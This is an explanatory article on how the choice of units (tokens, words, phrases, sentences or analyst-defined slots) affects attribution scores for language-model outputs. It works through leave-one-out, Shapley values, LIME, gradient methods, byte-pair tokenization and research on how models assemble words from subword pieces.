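# Units of perturbation in text attribution: tokens, words, phrases or sentences

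## What an attribution score measures and what counts as a unit

Text attribution explains a language model's output by scoring how much each part of the input text contributed to it. The model reads the input, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is an item in the model's fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of one. Many attribution methods remove or replace a part of the prompt, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. The resulting number is that part's attribution score. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, name some uses: crediting the sources behind an answer, finding context that a user could drop, and detecting certain poisoning attacks, in which someone plants text to steer the model.

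*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents the tools for language models that developers at Meta added to Captum, their open-source library of explanation methods. The paper uses one short prompt, "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer ...", which the model has to continue. In Captum's tutorial, a Llama 2 chat model continues it with travel, golf and hiking. Which parts of the prompt made the model write "golf"?

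The question has no answer until we choose which units to score. Someone who suspects that the city mattered wants a score for "Palm Coast". The model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can split "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m", so a list of token scores has no entry for the city, or even for "Palm". A list of word scores has separate entries for "Palm" and "Coast", and removing either word leaves something other than the city's name. A list of sentence scores combines the city with the state and the job, so it can't show whether Florida or the law firm led the model to mention golf. All of these lists may be correct, because they measure the effects of different units.

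Before a method can score the parts of an input, someone must decide what counts as a part. A unit is a part of the input that the method keeps or alters as a whole and that receives one score. A segmentation is a division of the text into units. This decision rarely comes up in much of machine learning because the data are already in columns. For example, a model that predicts disease from a patient's record has an input called "age", and age gets a score. Text has no columns, though the model does divide it into tokens. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argued that an explanation may need different inputs from the ones the model computes with, because people have to understand it. The paper called this second description of the input the "interpretable representation", and some authors call its units "interpretable features".

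### From a prompt to a number

Suppose the analyst has divided the prompt into *d* units, numbered 1 to *d*. A perturbation is a version of the prompt in which some of the units are absent. A presence vector *z* with *d* entries records which units remain. Entry *i* is 1 if unit *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. For example, if the units are "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", then (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) represents the original prompt and (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) represents the prompt without "Palm Coast".

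The model cannot take a row of zeros and ones as input, so the method also needs a rule *h* that turns *z* back into text. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this mapping an explicit part of the definition of an attribution method. The mapping leaves present units unchanged and uses a replacement rule to determine what takes the place of absent ones. The method can remove an absent unit, which is the default for templates in Captum, or replace it with a mask token or some other text, known as a baseline, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast".

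The replacement rule can produce out-of-distribution inputs, texts unlike those the model trained on. It also determines what the score compares. Deleting the city compares Palm Coast with no city, while replacing it with "Seattle" compares the two cities. If the replacement were a city with just as much golf, Palm Coast would score near zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate the point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit for the result when the reference is (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0). The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither answer is a mistake. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report the assumptions along with the scores.

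The last part of the definition is the target, the number whose change the method measures. A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the analyst has to choose a single number, usually the log probability of one fixed continuation. *ContextCite (2024)* defines the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each token's probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier part of the response. A score for "golf" in "travel, golf, and hiking" is therefore computed with "travel" already in the response. Captum also lets the analyst supply a custom target, such as the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

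We write *v*(*S*) for the value of the target when exactly the units in the set *S* are present, and *D* for the set of all *d* units. Then *v*(*D*) is the value for the original prompt, and *v*(∅) is the value when every unit is absent.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing explanation methods differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The framework takes the features as given. For text, we must first choose whether the features are tokens, words, phrases or sentences, and that choice affects all three.

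### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and surrogates

The simplest summary is leave-one-out. It removes one unit, keeps everything else, and takes the difference:

$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

The score of unit *i* measures how much the log-probability of the target falls when that unit alone is removed. If removing the city lowers the probability of "golf" from 0.20 to 0.05, the city's score is log 0.20 − log 0.05, or about 1.39. A negative score means that the unit made the continuation less likely. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure (2016)* applied this subtraction to words, phrases and single dimensions of the vectors that represent words inside a network. *AttriBoT (2024)* uses it for the sources in a long context and reports that the calculation takes one run of the model for the full prompt and one more for each unit.

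Researchers are still trying to reduce this computation. Liaw and colleagues proved in November 2026 that an algorithm can estimate all the leave-one-out values with a number of model evaluations that depends on the tolerated error, not on the length of the prompt. The guarantee holds if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that its output changes smoothly as the method gradually fades tokens out. They found behaviour consistent with this in a small Llama model. They state the result for tokens and note that it also applies to any other partition of the prompt.

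Leave-one-out can miss features that affect the output, as Captum's tutorial shows with the same prompt. Suppose a model predicts golf if Dave is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, and the prompt includes both facts. Removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still there. Both therefore get a score of zero, although removing them together would stop the model from predicting golf.

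The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a team among its players, deals with this by looking at every possible set of companions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of unit *i* is the average change in the target when *i* is added, taken over all orders of adding the units one at a time, starting with all of them absent. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the units in *S* are added before *i* in a random order. In the lawyer-or-Palm-Coast case, let the target be 1 if the model predicts golf and 0 if it does not. Adding the city raises the target from 0 to 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before the job, and changes nothing in the other half. The city and the job therefore each score one half. Shapley values always add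 up to *v*(*D*) − *v*(∅), the difference in the target between the original prompt and the empty one, but leave-one-out scores need not.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that satisfies three reasonable conditions. The scores must sum to the model's output, absent features must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if a change in the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same. The theorem holds for a given mapping *h*, so the units and the replacement rule must be chosen before it applies. A different segmentation has its own unique Shapley values, and the theorem gives no basis for preferring one segmentation over another. It therefore does not prove that Shapley values are the right explanation, although people sometimes read it that way.

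LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, takes another route. It generates many perturbations at random, runs the model on each, and fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The surrogate is usually linear, with weights *w* that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(z^{(k)}) \Bigl( v(z^{(k)}) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i^{(k)} \Bigr)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

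where *v*(*z*) is the target under presence vector *z*, *π* gives more weight to perturbations that resemble the original, and *Ω* penalises explanations with too many nonzero weights. In words: draw the best straight-line approximation to the model near this prompt, and read the score of unit *i* off its coefficient *w<sub>i</sub>*.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used words as the units and capped the number of words in an explanation. The method also works with larger units. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates (2026)* runs LIME on prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences. It deletes whole sentences, joins the remaining ones, and fits the weights to at most 1,000 perturbed prompts.

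The fitted coefficients depend on the weighting *π*. In the lawyer-or-Palm-Coast case, the two units that matter can be perturbed in only four ways. If all four count equally, each coefficient is one half, which agrees with the Shapley value. If the weights are concentrated near the original prompt, both coefficients shrink towards zero, which is the leave-one-out score. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes the regression return Shapley values for any model. A perturbation with *s* units present gets the weight (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *s*) · *s* · (*d* − *s*)], where C(*d*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* units out of *d*. This puts the most weight on perturbations that keep nearly all the units or almost none.

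All three methods need fewer model runs as the units get larger. The number falls most sharply for exact Shapley values, because the number of subsets doubles with every additional unit. The table gives the number of model runs for the Palm Coast prompt, which has 14 words and, in Captum's tutorial, 18 tokens.

| Units | Number of units | Runs for leave-one-out | Runs for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
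| Tokens | 18 | 19 | 262,144 |
| Words | 14 | 15 | 16,384 |
| Phrases (one plausible division) | 7 | 8 | 128 |
| Slots (name, city, state, job, pronoun) | 5 | 6 | 32 |
| Sentences (the second one unfinished) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders instead of running every subset. Still, the number of units matters when an exact calculation for a sentence and a half takes a quarter of a million runs. Coarser units require fewer runs but limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of important patches will explain the label, because the tone is not in any patch. Likewise, an explanation whose units are sentences cannot show that the word "lawyer" mattered and "Dave" did not.

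Gradient methods score tokens without removing them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which moves the vectors that represent the tokens in a straight line from a neutral baseline, often all zeros for text, to their real values and adds up how sensitively the output responds to each vector along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. The computation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations and requires access to the model's internals. It produces scores for tokens, even when the analyst wants scores for a different unit.

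### Where tokens come from

Token boundaries come from frequency counts, although tokens seem like the natural unit because the model supplies them. The most common procedure for setting these boundaries is byte-pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a data-compression algorithm so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle rare words. Models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 use it, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*.

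The procedure starts with every word of a training corpus split into single characters, or in many current models into bytes. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary has reached the size its designers want. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* gives a small example, a corpus that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The first merges are these:

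| Merge | Most frequent pair | Where it occurs | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | hug, pug, hugs | 20 | ug |
| 2 | u + n | pun, bun | 16 | un |
| 3 | h + ug | hug, hugs | 15 | hug |

To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the learned merges in the same order. For example, the word "bug" never occurred in the corpus. Merge 1 joins "u" and "g", but no merge joins "b" to "ug", so the word becomes two tokens, "b" and "ug". A token that is a piece of a longer word, like "ug", is called a subword. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, uses the same method on a larger scale, with 256 byte values as its starting units and 50,000 merges.

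Tokenization doesn't use grammar or meaning, so it sometimes splits words in unnatural places. Miglani and colleagues mention that a tokenizer can break "spending" into "_sp" and "ending", where the underscore stands for the space before the word. An English speaker would split it after "spend". A method that scores tokens separately will give "_sp" and "ending" their own scores, and it is hard to know how to use either one.

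Byte-pair encoding always splits a given text into the same sequence of tokens, called the canonical tokenization. Other token sequences can spell out the same string. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "_cat", which could be one token or two, "_c" and "at". The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

WordPiece, the tokenizer for BERT, an older family of Google models, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it favours pairs that occur together more often than the frequencies of their parts would suggest. It splits a new word by repeatedly taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits, and it marks each piece after the first with "##", so "hugs" can become "hug" and "##s", as Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* explains.

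### Five candidates

Tokens are the model's input, so using them means the analyst doesn't have to decide where to split the text. Words are the smallest units that most readers recognise, and *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution library that uses them by default because subwords are hard to interpret. Phrases keep together expressions such as "Palm Coast" that lose their meaning when split. Sentences and passages keep the number of units manageable in prompts many pages long. Slots that the analyst defines, such as "the city", allow a direct test of a specific suspicion, but the rest of the prompt, here eight of the fourteen words, gets no score.

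Arguments for these units differ on three questions. Can the model still evaluate the text after a unit is removed? What does a score for several words mean, when words can interact so that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects? Do larger units give better explanations, or just shorter ones?

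## The case for tokens

Tokens are the only units the model receives. It looks up a vector (an embedding) for each token and computes everything else from those vectors. If the tokenizer has split "Palm" in two, the input contains no vector for the whole word, and it never contains one for a sentence. Scoring tokens therefore means scoring the model's actual input, rather than a description of it in words.

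Tokens also spare the analyst from deciding how to divide the text. Using words means deciding whether "well-known" is one word or two, and where words end in a line of Python or in Chinese, which is written without spaces between them. Phrases require a parser, which can make mistakes, and a slot such as "the city" requires someone who already suspects that the city matters. Two people who study the same model with the same prompt get the same tokens without having to agree on how to divide the prompt.

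The last argument is that an analyst can later combine token scores into a sentence score, but cannot recover token scores from a sentence score. Starting with tokens therefore loses nothing, provided the method of combining them is sound.

### One pass for all the tokens

Removing tokens one at a time takes a model run for each. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) calls one such method, which sets token representations to zero inside the network, computationally heavy for this reason. Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs. The simplest is called gradient × input:

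$$\alpha_t = \langle \mathbf{e}_t, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} S \rangle$$

Here **e**<sub>t</sub> is the embedding of token *t*, and *S* is the target, such as the log probability of an answer. The gradient gives the rate at which *S* changes as each number in the embedding changes. The method multiplies each rate by the corresponding number and adds up the results. If the model were linear, the score would be exactly the change in *S* from replacing the embedding with zeros. Real models are not linear, so the score only approximates this change, but one forward pass and one backward pass produce scores for every token.

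*ABLE* (2026), which describes language models by their attribution scores on a set of multiple-choice questions, uses gradient × input largely because it takes so little computation. It also illustrates a drawback of tokens, which are a natural unit for studying one model but awkward for comparing several. The number of scores depends on the tokenizer, so the lists for two models with different tokenizers have different lengths and do not line up.

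Researchers are still developing methods at this level. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of token *t* as

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert \mathbf{v}^{\top} \mathbf{J}_t \rVert_2$$

The matrix **J**<sub>t</sub> records how each number in the model's final hidden vector, from which it computes the next-token probabilities, responds to each number in the embedding of token *t*. The vector **v** selects the property of the output to explain. Together, they give the distance the hidden vector moves along **v** when the token's embedding is shifted by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that has the most effect. Liu and colleagues offer three choices of **v**. Semantic Scope explains the score of one next token, Fisher Scope uses the direction in which the whole predicted distribution changes fastest, and Temperature Scope explains how confident the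 model is. Each needs one backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in their timing example, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

Their examples show a benefit of not grouping the text in advance. When a small LLaMA-3.2 model predicts that a person is "liberal", the method traces the prediction to the token "Columbia". It traces "conservative" to the two tokens "the South", although they had not been marked as a phrase. In a translation of Dante's *Inferno*, the model's "world" depends mainly on the Italian word "mondo", but in a line with no word-for-word English equivalent, each predicted word depends on several source tokens together. Fixing the units as words or as phrases would have made it harder to see that the model sometimes relies on one word and sometimes on several tokens together.

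To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. They did this for six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets, one of passages whose last word the model must predict and one of German–English translations. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best of their methods outperformed the best older one by a statistically significant margin. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients performed better in the other.

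The margins between gradient scores are small, though. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the prediction task, the summary score (more negative is better) was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient × input and −0.26 for tokens chosen at random. So gradient scores that take little compute can find tokens that matter, and the choice among these scores matters much less. The test doesn't show whether words would have done better, because it only removes tokens. The influence scores have no sign, so they cannot distinguish a token that raised the probability of an answer from one that lowered it.

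Token scores seem least reliable when the evidence is spread out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents another token-level method and compares it with existing ones on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Several existing methods are competitive with it when the answer depends on one short span. On film reviews, where many tokens together convey the sentiment, these methods all do much worse, and the new method has a large lead.

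### Meaning inside words

A single score for the word "unhappy" doesn't show how much "un-" and "happy" each contributed. If the model treats the word as negative because of its prefix, only scores for smaller units can show this.

In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-4, Llama 2 and Flan-T5 handle words of this kind, which linguists call affixal negations. They used integrated gradients to score the tokens for Flan-T5 in a task where the model labeled single words as positive, negative or neutral. Negative affixes received high scores when they turned a positive or neutral root into a negative word. This is the best direct evidence that scoring part of a word separately can be justified. However, it is limited to selected examples from one model, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the scores when the task was to say whether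 a word contained a negation.

Even when an affix matters, the tokenizer may not isolate it. Truong and colleagues ran several tokenizers on 2,089 affixal negations and counted how often the negative affix came out as a token of its own. The best tokenizer, T5's, managed it for about 75 per cent of the words. GPT-4's managed 67 per cent and BERT's 52 per cent. The word "anticlinal" shows what goes wrong:

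| Model | Tokens for "anticlinal" | Is there a token for "anti-"? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | anti, clin, al | Yes |
| GPT-4 | antic, l, inal | No, it is inside "antic" |
| Llama 2 | ant, ic, l, inal | No, it is split in two |

A list of token scores for GPT-4 would have an entry for "antic" and none for the prefix.

The models mostly understood the words anyway. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 recognised 89 per cent of the affixal negations, and Truong and colleagues found no significant correlation between correct splits and correct answers. They also added a hyphen, as in "un-intended", to force a split in the right place. For Llama 2, the share of correct splits rose from 66 to 98 per cent and accuracy on these words from 77 to 96 per cent. The better splits may have raised accuracy, but a hyphen also makes the prefix more conspicuous, and the experiment does not separate the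 two effects.

The argument is stronger for languages that, unlike English, express much of their grammar within words. The Turkish word "gelmeyecekti" means roughly "he or she was not going to come", and combines "gel" (come), "me" (not), "yecek" (future) and "ti" (past). A word-level explanation gives all of this a single score, so it can't show the effect of the negation separately.

Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, trained small recurrent networks on Turkish text that a grammatical analyser had split into stems and suffixes. Recurrent networks are an older design than the transformers behind current language models. Heatmaps showed much of the attribution weight on suffixes. The negation suffix "-ma" or "-me" stood out when the networks classified sentences, and case endings stood out when they identified names and dates. Endings for number, case and tense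 outweighed the stems when the networks labelled parts of speech. The networks also performed better than ones trained on whole words, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.75 on names and dates, compared with about 0.5.

Part of that gap has little to do with attribution, because Turkish has so many word forms that a word-level network often receives words that were not in its training data. A grammatical analyser made the study's splits, whereas the tokenizers of current language models rely on frequency counts. The study supports using a unit smaller than the word, but ordinary tokens match the unit it tested only when their boundaries happen to fall between the stem and its suffixes.

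A third kind of evidence concerns pieces with no meaning of their own. *DePass*, a method from Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), splits the vector at every position in the network into parts, one for each input token. It carries these parts through all the layers while holding fixed the attention weights and the activations of the feedforward layers, the network's other main component. The attention weights govern how much each position draws on the others. The final parts add up exactly to the logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability for the next token. Each token's share of the logit is its score.

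For the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the piece "Catal" scores 6.16 and "onia" 1.27. In another prompt, which lists fruits with their colours, "pur" scores 5.25 and "ple" only 0.14. Hong and colleagues suggest that a high score on one piece can indicate what triggers the model's memory of the full word. This is plausible, since "Catal" is nearly enough to identify Catalonia, but it is an interpretation of a few examples. A single score for the whole word would hide the difference between its pieces. The interpretation could be tested by changing "Catal" and "onia" separately and checking whether the model still recalls the place.

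### Combining the scores afterwards

Few people want to read a separate score for every token of a long prompt, but supporters of tokens argue that the scores can be combined afterward at whatever level is convenient.

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, built a tool at Google that works this way. It takes four steps:

1. The user selects a part of the model's response, such as a sentence, as the target.
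2. The tool runs the model with the response held fixed and computes the gradient of the target with respect to the embedding of every earlier token.
3. It turns each gradient into one number, either the gradient's length or gradient × input.
4. It adds up these numbers within each word, sentence, line or paragraph, and shows the totals as a heatmap.

To switch from words to paragraphs, the user only has to repeat the last step. The user can also define units with a search pattern, for example to treat each worked example in a prompt as one unit.

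Tenney and colleagues illustrate the tool with a prompt for recommending dishes that contains three worked examples. The model, a version of Google's Gemma, has told a user who cannot eat eggs that a quiche is "worth trying". The sentence-level heatmap highlights a line in one of the examples saying that onion soup contains onions, which the customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway. The developer sees that this is a copying mistake and corrects it. This one case doesn't show how often the tool helps, but it shows why someone might compute scores for tokens and view them by sentence.

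The fourth step contains a choice. The tool adds the scores, but it could also average them or take the largest. Here are some invented scores:

| Unit | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-piece word | 0.3, 0.0, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One-piece word | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sentence of 40 tokens | 0.02 each | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentence of 5 tokens | 0.5, then four zeros | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

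The three-piece word ranks above the one-piece word when token scores are summed, but below it when we take their mean or maximum. The ranking of the two sentences also reverses. The long sentence ranks higher by the sum because it has forty tokens, even though each has little effect.

The mean has the opposite fault. Suppose the short sentence gains ten tokens that score zero. Its sum and maximum stay at 0.5, but its mean falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, even though the token that matters has the same score. The maximum does not depend on length, but it reflects only one token's score, so it does not capture evidence that builds up over several tokens.

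For some methods there is a good reason to prefer the sum. Integrated gradients scores have a fixed total, and adding them up within sentences preserves that total, while taking their mean or maximum does not.

Gradient lengths have no such total to preserve, and the right way to combine them depends on how the perturbation is limited. If each token in a group may move by the same small amount, the largest possible effect is the sum of their scores. If the group as a whole may move by that amount, the largest effect is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. For the three-piece word, this is about 0.42, slightly more than the one-piece word's 0.4.

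Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look more important than they are, and that summing scores over many tokens can contribute to this. They report that this was not a major problem in the cases they tried, where short segments such as punctuation did not get high scores and important segments were still easy to find. They describe this evaluation as anecdotal, and it does not cover the harder case of a long, irrelevant paragraph beside a short, decisive one.

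The rule for combining token scores can change the ranking in real examples too. Hong and colleagues give scores for the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The tokenizer splits the surname into "Dar", "rie" and "ux", which score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36. The surname ranks well above "mother", which scores 2.09, if these scores are summed (6.05), but slightly below it if they are averaged (2.02).

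*DePass* can also treat a word as a single part from the start, so its scores allow a comparison with the sums:

| Word | Sum of its token scores | Score as one part |
|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | 7.43 | 6.38 |
| Danielle | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Darrieux | 6.05 | 4.12 |

The sum is too high for two of the words and too low for the third, so no fixed correction would turn one column into the other. In the Catalonia prompt, the token scores and the word scores both add up to the same logit, about 26.2, but treating "Catalonia" as one part moves about one point of that total to the other words. This happens because *DePass* divides the output of the feedforward layers among the parts, and the shares change when two parts become one. Methods that remove text can show a similar gap for a different reason, since removing two tokens together may not have the same effect as removing each alone.

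### Averaging over pairs of sentences

When the prompt and the response are both long, the tokens in both need to be combined. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) want to trace how a prompt affects a final answer through the reasoning that the model writes in between. They first build a table that scores the influence of every earlier token on every generated token. They then split the prompt and the response into sentences and average the block of scores for each pair of sentences.

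Suppose a prompt sentence has three tokens and a generated sentence has two, so their block has six scores. If the first prompt token scores 0.6 for one generated token and 0.3 for the other, and the remaining four scores are zero, the average is 0.15. If the prompt sentence had three more tokens with no influence, the average would be 0.075. A long generated sentence also dilutes the average.

After averaging, Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so the influences on each generated sentence add up to one. This produces a graph in which influence can flow from a prompt sentence through an intermediate step to the answer.

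They use this averaging for methods such as integrated gradients. For methods that perturb the text, they perturb whole sentences instead of tokens because it is more efficient. This limits the computational argument for tokens. Token scores take little extra computation when a backward pass yields all of them together, but leave-one-out needs more computation for tokens than for any larger unit.

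Their experiments also allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. One test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, in order of score, and measures how quickly the probability of the original response falls. On a question-answering dataset with Llama 3 8B, direct sentence scores did better than averaged integrated gradients (0.307 against 0.412, where lower is better). However, the test favours the direct method, which computes its scores using the same replacement.

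A second test, which avoids that problem, mixes irrelevant sentences into arithmetic questions and checks whether the explanation spreads its scores evenly over the relevant sentences. On this test, the averaged token scores did better on two of the four models and worse on the other two. The two approaches differ in attribution method as well as unit, so neither test can show which unit is better.

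Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, consider the same choice for "Himalayas", which the tokenizer splits into "Himal" and "ayas". They suggest either giving both tokens the average of their scores or treating them as a single player when computing Shapley values, so that they are always present or absent together. Averaging changes only the scores the reader sees and keeps the token as the unit of perturbation, while treating the tokens as one player makes the word the unit.

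## The case for words

People read words, so a score for a word means something to them, unlike a score for the "m" in "Palm" or for "##lm", a piece that BERT's tokenizer can cut from the middle of "ailments". Someone who wants to know whether a patient's ailments affected an answer needs one score for the whole word.

Words also allow comparisons between models with different tokenizers, because both models can have a score for "Palm" even if only one splits it. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses word scores partly for this reason, to compare models that detect biased sentences. It scores tokens with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's family of methods for estimating Shapley values. It then groups the tokens into words, using the tokenizer's boundary markers and the original text, and adds up the scores in each group.

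Adding up the token scores in each word gives every model scores for the same words, but the models were still tested on different altered texts, because the method removed each model's own tokens. Deleting whole words gives every model the same altered texts, such as "Dave lives in Coast, FL", so a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models.

### How models assemble words

In its early layers, a model combines the pieces of a word into a vector that represents the whole word, a process that researchers call detokenization. This weakens the case for tokens, which is that a model receives only tokens as input.

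Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied this process mainly in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces. They used a simple classifier to tell the words from the nonwords, given only the model's vector at the last piece. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89 per cent at layer 13. With the vector at the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61 per cent. If the classifier were only detecting pieces that often occur together, its accuracy at the second-to-last piece should have been higher. The result suggests that the model represents the word as complete once it reaches the last piece.

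They also tested whether this last vector identifies the word by putting it into a new prompt in place of a normal token and asking the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64 per cent of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. They could not recover about 23 per cent of the words from any layer, so the model may not have a single representation for every word.

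A further experiment shows that the model uses these representations. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries into two tokens and asked for their capitals, and the model answered correctly 88 per cent of the time. They then blocked the feedforward updates that carried the country's name, which were in about 5 per cent of the layers. Accuracy fell to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they blocked the same number of updates at random. This is the most relevant result for attribution, because it connects the representation of the whole word to the model's answer.

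Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the same process in GPT-2 without running the model. They split the first layer's attention scores into six terms, one of which depends mainly on which two tokens are involved and not on their positions. For the piece "iens", this term is highest for "_sap", which completes the word "sapiens", in two of the layer's attention heads. Other terms favour tokens that are close together, so the first layer links pieces that are both related and nearby.

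One of these two heads also links "_Jackson" to "_Peter", "_Jesse" and "_Michael", so the same mechanism seems to join pieces into words and words into names. This weakens the argument that the word is a special unit for the model, since the same evidence supports treating "Peter Jackson" as one unit.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in more detail. They took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them into pieces. They then compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word, both taken near the end of the network. They call the similarity of the two vectors canonicity.

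Some splits work much better than others. When "advanced" is split into "_ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible next words, such as "technology". When it is split into "_advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. The model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78 per cent of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24 per cent among the lowest fifth.

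To find where the assembly happens, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and measures the effect. They compared two kinds of pairs:

| Pair | What differs | Gap closed by copying attention output | Gap closed by copying feedforward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" | First piece | 53% | At most 28% |
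| "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od" | Second piece | 1% | 53% |

In each pair, the model assembles the first word well and the second badly. The percentages show how far copying a vector from the good run moved the bad run towards the good run's word, averaged over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. When the first pieces differed, the largest effect came from attention in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). When the second pieces differed, it came from the feedforward part of the same layer. Attention therefore carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feedforward part then combines it with the last piece.

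Attention also carries information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter ran a control with phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the attention output closed 6 per cent of the gap for these phrases, compared with 51 per cent for split words on the same measure. At this layer, the effect is much stronger within words than between neighbouring words.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers these steps take depends on how the model represents position. They take 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encodings, which give attention access to the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Longer words also take more layers, though not many more. Llama 2 7B has mostly assembled a two-piece word by layer 2 and a six-piece word by layer 6.

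Finally, Busigin and Pinter trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors, to predict whether the assembly will succeed. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. They left out the middle 60 per cent of cases, which made the task easier. Still, before giving a word's pieces a single score, an analyst could use a probe like this to help check whether the model has combined them.

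The main limitation is that these experiments only cover English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. The choice between token and word scores matters only for the rare words and names that the tokenizer splits, and these have no intact vector for comparison. Kaplan and colleagues did test such words, and their model failed to repeat almost a quarter of them.

Models also assemble parts of words before they form whole ones. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, looked for these partial words in several languages, from English to Gujarati. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The vector at "ay" already represents "Lay" in the first layer, and the full name appears at "la" in the fifth. The internal lexicon therefore contains prefixes as well as whole words, and the model builds the longer units from the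 shorter ones.

This research makes it harder to argue that tokens are the model's real units, but words are not the only alternative, since a prefix such as "un-" can still have its own effect. The research also explains why the score for a single piece of a word can be hard to interpret. If removing "Catal" from "Catalonia" changes the answer, that may be because the model can no longer assemble the name, rather than because "Catal" has a separate effect.

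### How LIME treats repeated words

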